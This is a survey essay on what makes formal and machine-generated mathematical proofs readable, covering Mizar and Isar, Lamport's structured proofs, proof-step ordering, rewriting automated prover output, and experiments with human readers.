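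Mizar comes with a program that finds which of these steps the checker doesn't need. Pak (2014), in *Improving Legibility of Natural Deduction Proofs Is Not Trivial*, warns that removing them shortens a proof but can make it harder to understand, because a removed step may be crucial to understanding the idea. Mizar's developers therefore let the proof's author decide whether to remove them.

Harrison added a Mizar-like style to the proof assistant HOL. Isar, the proof language of the proof assistant Isabelle, also follows Mizar. Blanchette and Smolka, who work on translating the output of automated provers into Isar, say its name stands for "Intelligible Semi-Automated Reasoning". Freek Wiedijk's formal proof sketches read even more like a textbook. They are declarative proofs with some steps and justifications left out, and the only errors the checker reports come from these gaps.

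The most extensive recent case for Isar comes from ALEXANDRIA, a project that hired professional mathematicians to formalise advanced mathematics in Isabelle. In *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician*, Paulson (2023) argues that a legible proof gives people their own reasons to believe a theorem, so they don't have to just trust the computer. His example is a proof of the formula for the derivative of a polynomial. It shows each sum as the variable of summation changes, and Paulson says readers need only a little training to make some sense of it.

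Several lines in the example end with a call to automation and a list of technical settings, so readers can see what each line claims but not always why it is true. They then have to judge the claim for themselves, as they would in a textbook. Harrison warns that powerful automation can allow steps too large for a person to follow.

Harrison and Paulson both think the declarative style suits most of pure mathematics but not all formal proofs. When people verify software or hardware, a single formula can fill a page. Restating it after every step would hide the small part that changed, and a command that names the change may be clearer. Harrison calls much of his evidence anecdotal, and Paulson reports no tests with readers.

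### Lamport's numbered proofs

Declarative proofs can still be too long to take in. Lamport (1993), in *How to Write a Proof*, proposed arranging them in levels, so that readers can stop at the level of detail they need. Lamport is a computer scientist, and he meant the format mainly for ordinary proofs that no machine checks. This version of one of his examples gives the details of step 3 and omits those of steps 1 and 2:

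```
Theorem.  No rational number r satisfies r² = 2.
Assume that r is rational and r² = 2. We derive a contradiction.

1.  Choose integers m and n with no common factor such that r = m/n.
2.  2 divides m.
3.  2 divides n.
    3.1.  Choose an integer p such that m = 2p.
          Proof: By 2.
    3.2.  n² = 2p²
          Proof: 2 = (m/n)² = 4p²/n².
    3.3.  Q.E.D.
          Proof: By 3.2, since a number is even if its square is even.
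4.  Q.E.D.
    Proof: 2 and 3 contradict 1.
```

A reader starts with steps 1 to 4, then opens the proof of any step that isn't obvious. On a screen, the other proofs can stay hidden. Every level ends with "Q.E.D.", which stands for that level's goal, so the writer has to explain why the steps are enough to prove it.

Each step has a name so that later steps can cite it. In deep proofs the names get long, so Lamport shortens 3.1.1.1.2 to ⟨5⟩2, the second step at the fifth level. Several steps may share this name, but a proof may cite only earlier steps at its own level or at the levels that contain it, so the name always refers to the most recent ⟨5⟩2.

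Arranging a proof in levels also solves a problem raised by Mathlib's contributors, that splitting a proof into 50 lemmas gives them all equal prominence. Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, warns that turning every subproof into a lemma would bury the interesting results. In a hierarchy, the top few steps show the plan and the smaller steps stay beneath them. Lamport suggests about 4 to 10 steps per level.

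Lamport's other main reason is that the format exposes gaps and mistakes. He applied it to a short textbook proof that a function with a positive derivative is increasing. The original proof shows that f(b) > f(a) for two points a < b, but omits the reason this proves the theorem. He also reread a published proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of sets, several times without finding anything wrong. When he began to rewrite it in levels, he found an error within minutes.

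But Lamport found this error while writing a structured proof, not while reading one. A mathematician who tried the same exercise found the mistake only when typing up the proof to send to Lamport. The format may therefore help writers more than readers.

Mathematicians have mostly resisted Lamport's proof format. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport recalls that people at his first talk accused him of trying to take the fun out of mathematics. Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* reports that at a later talk in Heidelberg, some thought the format would damage the beauty of their work, and others thought it would fail for research proofs. Lamport considers the objections he has heard essentially emotional.

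The objection that structured proofs don't explain why a proof works seems more serious. A referee complained that one of Lamport's long proofs did not clearly separate trivial manipulations from surprising steps. Another found the levels very helpful when read from the top down, but also wanted a few words at the start about the idea of the proof. In 1993 Lamport conceded that the format did not seem ideal for people who want only the important ideas. His remedy is to add an informal sketch before any part of the proof that needs one. A program can count levels and steps, but someone who understands the proof has to write the sketches. Education researchers have tested a related format on students, with mixed results.

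### Finding the best order

Lamport leaves the order of the steps to the writer, but a program could choose it. Pak treats a proof as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that cites it. Other arrows run from the step that introduces a variable to the steps that mention that variable. Any order in which all the arrows point forwards gives a correct proof, so the task is to find the most readable order.

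Pak's criteria come from a rule that the linguist Otto Behaghel formulated for sentences, that things which belong together in thought also stand close together. Two of the criteria are:

- **"Then" steps.** Count the steps that cite the step immediately before them, which in Mizar begin with the word "then". More is better.
- **Total distance.** For each citation, subtract the position of the cited step from the position of the step that cites it, then add up the results. Less is better.

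Here is an invented proof with five steps:

```
A.  a ≤ 10        given
B.  b ≤ c         given
C.  c ≤ 5         given
D.  b ≤ 5         by B and C
E.  a + b ≤ 15    by A and D
```

In this order, D cites B from two steps away and C from one, and E cites A from four steps away and D from one. The total distance is 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 8. Some other orders do better or worse:

| Order | "Then" steps | Total distance |
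|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 8 |
| B, C, A, D, E | 1 | 8 |
| B, C, D, A, E | 2 | 6 |

The last order is the best on both criteria. It also keeps B, C and D together, and since nothing else cites B or C, a reader can remember b ≤ 5 as a small lemma and forget how it was derived. Pak makes the same point about runs of "then" steps where later steps cite only the last step of the run.

In larger proofs, the criteria can conflict. Pak's main example is a 17-step Mizar proof about inverses in a field, which has 359,598 possible orders. As first written, it has only one "then" step, while the best orders have 12. One of these also has the smallest total distance, 38, but it needs four labels (the names that steps need when a step other than the next one cites them). Some orders need only three labels, but their total distance is at least 41. Another possible criterion is the longest single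 distance. It can be as low as 5, but only with at least six labels.

### Why the best order is hard to find

Pak proved that finding the best order is NP-complete for both criteria in the list. This means a program can quickly check how well a given order scores, but no known method quickly finds the best order for every proof. A method that did would also give fast solutions to a wide range of other hard problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

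For "then" steps, Pak starts from one of these hard problems, which is to find the fewest arrows we must remove from a network of one-way arrows so that nobody can travel in a circle. Pak shows how to turn any such network into a proof graph whose best order gives the answer. A fast method for ordering proofs would therefore solve the network problem too. This holds even if no step cites more than two others or is cited by more than two. For total distance, the ordering problem includes a known NP-complete problem as a special case.

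Minimising the number of labels is NP-complete for proof graphs in general, but a program can do it quickly in Mizar. If a step introduces a variable with a property that a later step cites, Mizar requires a label on the earlier step, and this rule removes the difficult choices.

These results concern the worst cases and the exact best order, so they don't rule out large improvements from simpler methods. In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) reordered 47,248 proofs from the main library of the proof assistant Metamath. Metamath files list steps in the order that suits the checker. In one proof, the first step isn't used until 47 steps later.

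Lindsay and colleagues measure blackboard space instead of distances. They count the results a lecturer would have to keep on the board if each were erased after its last use, and record both the peak and the total over all steps. In the five-step example, the order A, B, C, D, E has a peak of 3 and a total of 9, whereas B, C, D, A, E has a peak of 2 and a total of 7. Their program works back from the conclusion and, roughly, deals first with the premises whose own proofs need the most space.

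In proofs that use some step more than once, this reduced the peak by 24% and the total by 25% on average. In the others, the reductions were 12% and 14%. The total rose in about 4% of the first group and fewer than 1% of the second. But these scores can conflict as well. In one proof, the total fell from 31 to 27 while the peak rose from three to four. In another, both blackboard scores improved, but the average distance between a step and its citations got slightly worse.

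### An assumption about memory

To choose between these scores, we need to know how people read proofs. Pak assumes that a step is easier to understand if the previous step supplies part of what it needs, because that part is still in the reader's working memory. He cites Behaghel's law and research on how people process sentences. But a reader can look back at an earlier line, and an expert may remember a familiar result without effort, however far back it is.

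Counting results on a blackboard also treats a ≤ 10 and a page-long formula as equally hard to remember, so Lindsay and colleagues suggest giving complicated formulas more weight in future. They acknowledge that their scores reflect the demands on the audience, not on the lecturer who planned what to erase, and that reordering may not help much when even the best order needs a lot of memory.

An order that reduces how much readers must remember may make it harder for them to orient themselves. In the five-step example, the best order does not state a ≤ 10 until it is needed. Many writers would state all three assumptions first so that readers know what they have to work with, but none of the scores measure this benefit.

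These scores are based on a claim about what readers find easy to follow. If that claim is wrong, a better optimiser will make the proofs fit it more closely without necessarily making them easier to read.

The claim is at least easy to test fairly, because two orderings of the same proof contain the same steps. If comparable groups of readers understand one ordering better, the difference can't be due to length or missing detail. In *The impact of proof steps sequence on proof readability*, Pak and Schubert (2016) set out an experiment on the effect of order, but Lindsay and colleagues did not test their reordered proofs on readers.

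## Can the output of automated provers be rewritten as an argument people can follow?

Programs can turn an automated prover's output into a shorter and more direct proof, but the result often still reads oddly. Reordering the steps doesn't help much, because many are steps no person would write. A program can reverse and merge these steps using only the structure of the proof. But its designers also need to know something about readers to decide what to leave out and how to phrase the rest.

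### What a prover produces

Many of the strongest automated provers, including Vampire, build on resolution, a method Robinson published in 1965. The prover assumes the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. It breaks the assumptions and the negated goal into clauses, which are lists of simple statements joined by "or", and combines the clauses in pairs. For example, from "A or B" and "not A, or C" it derives "B or C". Superposition extends the method to equations by replacing one side of an equation with the other inside a clause.

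Suppose we know that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor, and we want to prove that there is a prime number. A prover might produce this:

```
1.  x ≤ 1, or f(x) is prime     assumption
2.  91 > 1                      assumption
3.  y is not prime              the goal, negated
4.  x ≤ 1                       from 1 and 3
5.  contradiction               from 2 and 4
```

Lines 1, 3 and 4 hold for every value of their variables. The prover introduced the symbol f, which logicians call a Skolem function, to replace the words "there is" in the assumption, so f(x) stands for a prime divisor of x. The proof does not show what f means, because the statement that f(x) divides x is in a separate clause that the proof never uses.

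Line 4, that no number is greater than 1, is absurd and follows only because line 3 is false. A long proof mixes lines like this with true ones, and the reader has to keep track of which are which.

The steps in machine-generated proofs are also tiny. In *Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs*, Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues show a 26-line proof, produced by the prover Vampire, that flipping a two-way switch changes its position. Twelve of the lines only negate, tidy or reformat an earlier line.

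### Turning the argument round

One early remedy was to translate these proofs into natural deduction, a system of logic whose rules are closer to ordinary reasoning. For instance, to prove "if A, then B", we assume A and prove B. But the standard translation still derives the theorem through several levels of proof by contradiction, according to *Translating Machine-Generated Resolution Proofs into ND-Proofs at the Assertion Level*.

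Blanchette and colleagues remove the contradiction. Their program marks every line that depends on the negated goal, which in the example means lines 3, 4 and 5. It then negates the marked lines and runs the steps between them backwards. Line 4 becomes "some number is greater than 1" and line 3 becomes "some number is prime". The step that led from line 3 to line 4 now leads the other way:

```
91 > 1, so some number is greater than 1.
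By line 1, some number is therefore prime.
```

Sometimes the contradiction comes from two marked lines, say "not A" and "not B". The direct proof then begins with "A or B" and derives the goal in each case. If the two cases share later steps, the program rejoins them as soon as it can, so it never writes the same step twice. The direct proof has one step for each step of the original, plus a few to introduce the cases. The method therefore works even on proofs with thousands of steps.

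### Merging small steps

A direct proof can still be far too detailed. In natural deduction, it takes several steps to get from a ∈ U and U ⊆ F to a ∈ F:

```
1.  U ⊆ F means: for every x, if x ∈ U, then x ∈ F.
2.  For every x, if x ∈ U, then x ∈ F.
3.  If a ∈ U, then a ∈ F.
4.  a ∈ F.
```

A step in a textbook proof would read "a ∈ F, since U ⊆ F". Huang (1994), in *PROVERB*, describes a system that rewrites machine proofs in steps of this size. Huang had found that most steps in textbook proofs apply a definition or theorem, and calls this the assertion level. For each step of a machine proof, PROVERB checks whether it follows from earlier steps by a single use of one of the definitions or theorems behind it. If so, the program deletes everything in between.

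Huang's main example is the theorem that a group and its subgroup have the same unit element. PROVERB reduced a 134-line proof of it to 15 steps, 11 of which apply a definition or theorem. Neatly written proofs shrink to about a third of their length, and proofs with machine-generated detours shrink more. But PROVERB does poorly on proofs that are mostly indirect, because most of their lines derive only a contradiction and so don't match any definition or theorem. Making such proofs direct before merging their steps therefore helps.

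Blanchette and colleagues use a different rule for merging steps. If only one later step uses a fact, their program tries to combine that step with the one that proves the fact. It keeps the merged step if Isabelle takes at most 50% longer to check it than the two separate steps. They chose this test because speed can be measured, whereas "intelligibility is in the eye of the beholder". Users who want to understand a proof can tell the program to merge less.

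After both repairs, the switch proof has two steps. The first is that flipping a switch that is off does not leave it off, and the second is that flipping never leaves any switch as it was. As Blanchette and colleagues point out, a person would probably treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, but here the "on" case is implicit in the second step.

### How well the repairs work in Isabelle

Sledgehammer sends an Isabelle user's goal to several automated provers, along with hundreds of facts from the library. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer usually reports only the facts that prover used, and one of Isabelle's own tactics uses them to find a proof again. If the tactic fails, Sledgehammer writes out a full proof in the declarative Isar style.

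Blanchette and colleagues tested seven provers on 2,461 goals, which produced 7,893 proofs:

| Result | Proofs |
|---|---|
| One-line proof worked | 7,734 |
| Only the full Isar proof worked | 104 |
| Neither worked | 55 |

The overall success rate is 99.3%, but the program needed a full Isar proof in only 159 cases and succeeded in 104 of them, or 65%. Success means that Isabelle accepted the proof, so neither figure measures readability.

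In some of their examples from real use, every step is a plain equation or inequality that a reader could follow. Others are odder, and one includes the step "n − n is less than the length of this list, or n < n". Blanchette put that proof into his own work unchanged, and a month later Sledgehammer found a one-line replacement.

In another example, the proof relies on an invented function called mm, which takes two sets. The proof is hard to make sense of until the reader notices that mm picks an element of the first set that is not in the second, if there is one. A short comment would have made this clear, but the program cannot determine which facts about mm are worth mentioning.

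### Rewriting the Robbins proof

People have put the most effort into rewriting a proof from 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had conjectured that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. With + for "or" and n for "not", the third is

**n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x**

Neither Robbins nor Alfred Tarski and his students could prove that all Robbins algebras are Boolean. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that his prover EQP proved it after searching for about eight days. The proof built on earlier work by Steve Winker, who had shown, by hand but with ideas from provers, that it is enough to find C and D such that n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the assumption that no such C and D exist and derived a contradiction.

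EQP could not yet write its proofs in a form that a simple program could check, so McCune used its proof to guide another prover, OTTER, to one that could be checked. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) reports that a system called ILF then restructured and presented OTTER's proof. McCune published simpler proofs the following year. Mathematicians including Bernd Dahn and Stanley Burris wrote versions for people to read. *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) formalises the theorem in Mizar, drawing on both McCune's version and Dahn's.

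It is easy to show one way a person can help here. The Robbins equation is hard to take in, but we can restate it as a rule:

```
If n(a + n(b)) = c, then n(c + n(a + b)) = a.
```

Applying the rule to its own conclusion gives n(a + n(a + b + c)) = c, so we can add a + c to b without changing the value of n(a + n(b)). A reader can remember this fact and recognise it later. Without it, a proof would have to repeat both substitutions each time the fact was needed, often inside much longer formulas.

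A rewritten proof may still lack a guiding idea. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, distinguish proofs that have a story, in which one or two ideas overcome the main difficulty, from proofs that are a series of rather arbitrary steps. They put the Robbins proof in the second group, though they say someone may still find a more conceptual argument.

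People still do this kind of rewriting. Kocsis, Le Floch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that the project settled all 22,028,942 possible implications between 4,694 algebraic laws. One of these implications is that if x = (y◇x)◇((x◇z)◇z) always holds, there is only one element. In a draft of the paper, they wrote that every known proof of this implication relied on a computer. Le Floch then posted a proof that people can read, in *Alternative proofs of E1689⊢E2* (2025). The initial idea for some of its lemmas came from the prover Prover9, so Le Floch wasn't sure whether to call the proof computer-assisted.

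### What to say and what to leave out

A program can reverse and merge steps using only the proof and the definitions it cites. To decide which steps are too obvious to mention, it also needs information about what the reader already knows. *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs* (Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy, 2004) describes a system meant to keep only the "mathematically interesting parts" of a proof, but a step that is routine for a researcher may be the whole difficulty for a student.

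The wording of a machine-generated proof can also state things that readers would take for granted. Ganesalingam and Gowers quote a 1987 system that turned proofs into English sentences, several of which began "By modus ponens, we have". (Modus ponens is the rule that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true.) The phrase describes the structure of the proof exactly, but they remark that no mathematician would bother to mention modus ponens.

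Programs often handle these choices with structural rules based on what their designers know about readers. After stating a fact about a and b, for example, PROVERB chooses a next step that is also about a and b over one that brings in c. Huang's reason is that writers tend to finish with the objects they are discussing before they introduce new ones. PROVERB also has 12 patterns for arguments with a particular structure, such as a proof by cases, and five that are more general. A computer can apply these rules without a model of the reader, but Huang had to know how people write to choose them.

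### Provers that work more like people

Another approach is to design the prover so that its proofs need less rewriting. In the early 1990s Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang did this for geometry. Most geometry provers at the time replaced points with coordinates, which can produce polynomials with hundreds or thousands of terms. Chou, Gao and Zhang's area method instead uses areas and ratios of lengths, and removes the constructed points from the goal one at a time, starting with the last one constructed.

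Ceva's theorem is a good example. Take a triangle ABC with a point P inside. The lines AP, BP and CP meet the opposite sides at D, E and F, with D on BC, E on CA and F on AB. The theorem is that

**(AF/FB) × (BD/DC) × (CE/EA) = 1**

The triangles ACP and BCP share the side CP, so their areas are in the ratio AF/FB. This removes F from the formula, and the same argument removes D and E:

```
AF/FB = area ACP / area BCP
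BD/DC = area ABP / area ACP
CE/EA = area BCP / area ABP
```

When we multiply the three lines, all the areas cancel.

Chou, Gao and Zhang measured readability by the number of terms in the largest expression in a proof and the number of times the proof removes a point. In this proof, the largest expression has one term and three points are removed, so it scores very well. The number of terms is a sensible measure of how much algebra a reader has to work through, but it doesn't measure whether the reader sees why areas are useful here, which is the idea they would need for another problem.

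Ganesalingam and Gowers built a prover that imitates how mathematicians solve routine problems, mostly about metric spaces (sets with a notion of distance). It avoids large searches and never goes back to try another route. Each kind of move has its own sentence template, so the program can write up the steps of a proof in the order it found them.

The first draft repeats itself. It might state that x ∈ A and then begin the next sentence with "Since A is open and x ∈ A". A second pass changes this to "Therefore, since A is open". A program can make this change just by comparing neighbouring sentences, but the change is justified because readers can supply the missing fact themselves.

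### Could readers tell?

To test the program's proofs, Ganesalingam and Gowers asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove five theorems that the program had also proved. They posted all 15 proofs on Gowers's blog and invited readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style, without mentioning that a program had written five of them. None of the commenters suspected this, but they preferred the human proofs for most of the problems.

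Some of the criticisms concern choices that structure doesn't settle. Readers liked it when a writer restated what remained to be proved after unpacking a definition, which the program didn't do. They also disliked how the program explained its choice of a suitable number. To prove that the intersection of two open sets is open, we need a distance δ that is no larger than either of two given distances. The program derived both conditions before choosing the smaller distance, but its critics wanted the answer straight away. A student who wanted to know how to find δ might have preferred the longer version.

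Ganesalingam and Gowers then ran a second test, in which they told readers that a program had written one of the three proofs of each theorem and asked which one. Every problem received at least 300 votes, and the first received more than 1,000. About half the voters chose correctly, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Slightly under half of the voters who chose correctly said they were certain. The program ended every proof with "we are done", which made its proofs easier to identify.

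The tests show that a program can imitate a mathematician's style on easy problems, but not that readers understood its proofs, because nobody had to answer questions about them or find a mistake. Votes on a blog are also weak evidence about mathematicians in particular, as Ganesalingam and Gowers acknowledge. The number of votes doubled within hours of the post appearing on Hacker News, a technology news site, although the proportions changed little.

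### Explanations by language models

Language models can write fluent mathematical prose without templates and adjust the level of detail when readers ask, so they might seem to solve the problem of what to say. Wolfram asks whether modern AI could "humanize" the 307-step proof of his axiom for Boolean algebra, and has made this an open challenge.

A template system like Ganesalingam and Gowers's produces each sentence from a particular move in the proof, so the text can't easily diverge from the argument. A language model's explanation has no comparable link to the formal proof. The proof assistant checks only the formal proof, and people who rely on the explanation because they can't follow that proof would struggle to notice a mistake in the explanation.

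*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports what a human reviewer found in proofs that an AI agent wrote for people to read. The proofs concern a part of Sledgehammer that decides where to write the types of the objects in a formula. Isabelle needs some of these types to read the formula back correctly, but writing them everywhere would make the formula illegible. Blanchette and colleagues had described the method without proving that it works. The agent had to state precisely and prove that the method gives Isabelle enough type information and that none of it is redundant.

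The reviewer found that the agent had proved both claims only for a special case, for no good reason. The claim about redundancy was also stated in a way that made it trivially true. To see how this can happen, suppose we want to say that every label on a diagram is needed, but write "for each label, there is a set of labels without it that leaves the diagram unclear". The empty set will usually satisfy this, however many useless labels the diagram has.

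A proof assistant would not catch such a mistake, because a trivially true statement is still true. The agent corrected its work each time the reviewer pointed out a problem, and its explanations improved significantly, but finding the problems took the reviewer a lot of work. The agent started from an informal description, whereas Rubinstein's AI-assisted draft guide to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is closer to an explanation of a formal proof. The guide doesn't yet explain why the main inequality holds.

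## What do experiments with readers of proofs show?

No experiment described here shows that people understand shorter proofs better. Students in one small study rated short proofs easier than long ones, but the published results don't show which they understood better. Rearranging a proof has had mixed effects on test scores. Training students to read more actively has raised their scores without any change to the proofs.

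### Proofs arranged in levels

In 1983 Uri Leron proposed a format for teaching proofs. Like Lamport's, it puts the plan first and the details in lower levels. Between levels, a passage Leron called an "elevator" can explain a choice that would otherwise look arbitrary. Many educators recommended the format, but Fuller, Weber and colleagues knew of no evidence that it helped anyone understand a proof when they wrote *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014).

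They tested it on two proofs. One shows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. All other odd primes leave remainder 1. Here is a condensed version of the ordinary, linear proof:

```
1.  A product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1.
2.  Suppose only finitely many primes leave remainder 3.
    Call them 3, p₂, …, pₙ.
3.  Let M = 4p₂…pₙ + 3.
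4.  None of 3, p₂, …, pₙ divides M, and neither does 2.
5.  So every prime factor of M leaves remainder 1, and by line 1 so does M.
6.  But M leaves remainder 3, which is a contradiction.
```

The structured version begins with the aim, which is to find a number M that no prime on the list divides but that must have a prime factor with remainder 3. It then explains where M comes from, starting with a first guess of multiplying 4 by all the primes on the list and adding 1. The prime factors of that number might all leave remainder 1. Adding 3 instead solves this but makes M divisible by 3, so we leave 3 out of the product. The fact about products in line 1 comes last, as a lemma. This version is longer than the linear one because it includes the plan and the reasons for choosing M.

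The other proof uses calculus to show that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except 0. Fuller and colleagues recruited 300 mathematics students from 50 highly ranked American departments. Each student read one of the two proofs online, in a version chosen at random, and then answered questions without looking back. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Calculus, linear | Calculus, structured | Primes, linear | Primes, structured |
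|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Adapt the method to a new case | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Explain how a step is justified or used | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences are statistically significant. Readers of the structured version were better at choosing a summary of the calculus proof, but worse at applying the argument of the proof about primes to an example. The first result is not surprising, because the structured version opens with something close to a summary. It also only just passes the usual threshold (p = 0.043), and a study with nine questions has a fair chance of producing one such result by luck. Fuller and colleagues suggest that the linear proof helped with the example because it gives the steps in the order a reader would carry them out.

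The study could also have missed real effects. An experimenter needs about 290 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% on a single question. The calculus proof had 67 readers for the linear version and 135 for the structured one, and the proof about primes had about half as many.

Reading a description of the structured format before the proof made students like the format more. Of the students who read the description, 33 viewed the format favourably and 21 unfavourably, compared with 20 and 37 of those who did not. But they did slightly worse on seven of the nine questions, although none of these differences was significant. Students' ratings of their own understanding were almost the same for every version. Anyone who had asked only whether students liked the format would have concluded that the description helped.

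Fuller and colleagues also interviewed 18 students who had read structured proofs, and 14 complained that the proofs jumped around. The claims in the plan are far from their proofs, and one student drew arrows to connect them. This supports Pak's assumption that related steps should be close together, though the evidence is complaints rather than test scores. Five students valued the opening summary and four disliked it. It seemed to help those who already knew the method, but one student had to read the second level before the first made sense.

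These students had little or no experience with the format, and Leron recommended it mainly for long, complicated proofs. It might work better for readers who are used to it or for proofs that are hard to take in as a whole.

Other new formats have also had limited success. Lara Alcock designed "e-proofs", which highlight the logical connections in a proof on screen. Fuller and colleagues report that students who used one did no better on a test than those who read the same proof as ordinary text, and did worse than those who saw it in a lecture. A generic proof works through a single example using steps that would apply to any other. In one experiment, students who read generic proofs did better on unfamiliar proofs, but there were only three or four such readers. In a doctoral thesis on proof comprehension, Hodds (2014) writes that changes to the text have often been less successful than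 researchers would have liked.

### The same text, read differently

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and new undergraduates as they judged whether short arguments were valid proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth more between consecutive lines, which suggests they were working out why each line followed from the one before. The mathematicians did not always agree on which arguments were valid.

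We can't tell from eye movements what anyone understood. But if Inglis and Alcock are right about what the mathematicians were doing, much of the work of reading a proof is filling the gaps between lines, which a line count doesn't measure. Deleting a step leaves one line fewer to read but a larger gap to fill, so it helps the reader only if that gap is easy.

Self-explanation training teaches students to do this work deliberately, by stopping after each line to explain to themselves how it follows from earlier lines or from what they already know. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension*, tested a simple booklet that directs students' attention to the logical relationships in a proof. In their first experiment, students who had used the booklet gave better explanations and scored higher on a comprehension test. In the second, students'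 eye movements showed that they engaged more with the proof. In the third, students studied the booklet for 15 minutes during a lecture, and their comprehension improved. The effect persisted over time.

A structural proxy gives a proof the same score whether or not its readers have had this training. It might still rank two proofs correctly for both trained and untrained readers, but it can't predict how well either group will understand a proof. The two groups may also differ in which of two proofs they understand better. For example, a proof with larger gaps might be better for trained readers but too hard for untrained ones.

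### Written proofs linked to Lean

Formal proofs can also help readers who never look at the code. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*, built a system that takes an ordinary written proof, has an AI write a matching proof in Lean, and links the two step by step. The reader sees the written proof and can pick a number to have the system work out each step for that number, using values from the Lean proof. Clicking on a statement shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

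One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. This is because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and both factors are greater than 1. A reader who wonders why x has to be greater than 2 can move a slider to 2. x² − 1 is then 3, which is prime, and the system marks the steps that no longer hold. The factor x − 1 is now 1, so the factorisation no longer shows that x² − 1 isn't prime.

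Sixteen computer science students used the system to study one pair of theorems for 15 minutes. They studied another pair with the written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. All but one had taken an introductory course on proofs. They then answered questions from memory, and a grader marked the answers without knowing which tool the student had used:

| | Linked proofs | Written proofs and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
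| Average mark for correctness, out of 3 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Answers that referred to specific steps | 38% | 11% |
| Steps put in the right position in a scrambled proof | 59% | 64% |

The difference in the last row is not significant, so the system improved students' answers but not their memory for the order of the steps. The questions covered what depends on what, why the assumptions matter, and what two related proofs have in common.

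An instructor also compared students' descriptions of the proofs in pairs, and preferred those written after using the linked proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. Some of this preference may reflect style. In one comparison, the instructor chose a description with the algebra written out over one with the idea explained in words, reasoning that students must learn to use precise notation. The marks for correctness are better evidence of comprehension, although they come from a single grader and a small group of students.

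The study doesn't show which part of the system helped. Students tried an average of 10.8 examples with the linked proofs, but asked Gemini only 2.8 questions. They rated the worked examples 3.6 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and the feature that shows earlier steps 3.3. Kambhamettu and colleagues think being able to try examples quickly may explain much of the benefit. They also suggest the system's novelty may have made students more engaged.

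Pak uses the same kind of links between steps to score different orders, but here readers can navigate by following the links that matter to them. Kambhamettu and colleagues recorded sessions with 12 students, and 11 of them read some steps out of order.

The system also needs a Lean proof that states its intermediate steps, so a heavily golfed proof would be a poor basis for this kind of reading aid. Kambhamettu and colleagues told the AI to state each step as an intermediate claim with `have`, in the same order as the written proof. Without these claims, the system would have no values to show beside the written steps. Aryal's measure counts such a claim as waste if the proof uses it only once, and a golfing program would try to remove it. In one test outside the study, the Lean proof ended with a tactic that proved the goal without stating anything new, and the system couldn't find any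 earlier step that the ending depended on.

### Short and long versions of the same proof

The most direct comparison of short and long proofs comes from research on description logics, which are formal languages for defining categories and how they relate. Medical databases use them to define terms, and in one real case a poorly chosen definition implied that amputating a finger is a way of amputating the hand. A proof of such a conclusion can help the database's developers find the error.

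Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, tested how long such proofs should be. In one of their four examples, the definitions imply that there are no cell cultures. The argument is roughly this:

```
Every cell culture contains an atom, and contains only cells.
So every cell culture contains something that is both an atom and a cell.
Every cell is a compound, but no atom is a compound.
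So nothing is both an atom and a cell.
So there are no cell cultures.
```

The long version breaks this into smaller steps. For instance, it states twice that anything which is both an atom and a cell is an atom and a cell. Borgwardt and colleagues made the short version by leaving out these trivial steps and merging a few others. They also presented each version both as text and as a tree of formulas in which each conclusion appears below the statements it follows from.

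Sixteen students with some knowledge of logic each read four proofs, one for each combination of length (short or long) and format (text or tree), and rated each proof's difficulty immediately after reading it. They rated the short proofs as easier in both formats, and format made no significant difference to the ratings. Length and format together explained only 14% of the variation in ratings.

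At the end, the students ranked the four kinds of proof from 1 for the easiest to 4 for the hardest:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1.5 | 2 |
| Text | 2 | 3.5 |

These figures are medians. The long text ranked significantly worse than both short versions, but none of the other differences was significant. Shortening the text therefore made a clearer difference than shortening the tree. One likely reason is that the text repeats a statement whenever a later step needs it, and students complained about the repetition. The one student who ranked the long text first said the redundancy helped connect the parts.

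These findings concern how difficult the proofs seemed to the students. The students also summarised each proof aloud as they read, and a logic expert watched the recordings and scored their understanding from 1 to 3, but Borgwardt and colleagues don't report these scores separately for short and long proofs. In a later paper on the same series of studies, *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues mention that they excluded one participant who rated the proofs as easy without having understood them. That mismatch was obvious enough for an expert to notice, but smaller differences between ratings and understanding may have been missed.

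Not all readers prefer short versions, either. Alrabbaa and colleagues cite an experiment in which computer scientists read short and long explanations of the same kind. The participants' opinions about conciseness were mixed and not very strong.

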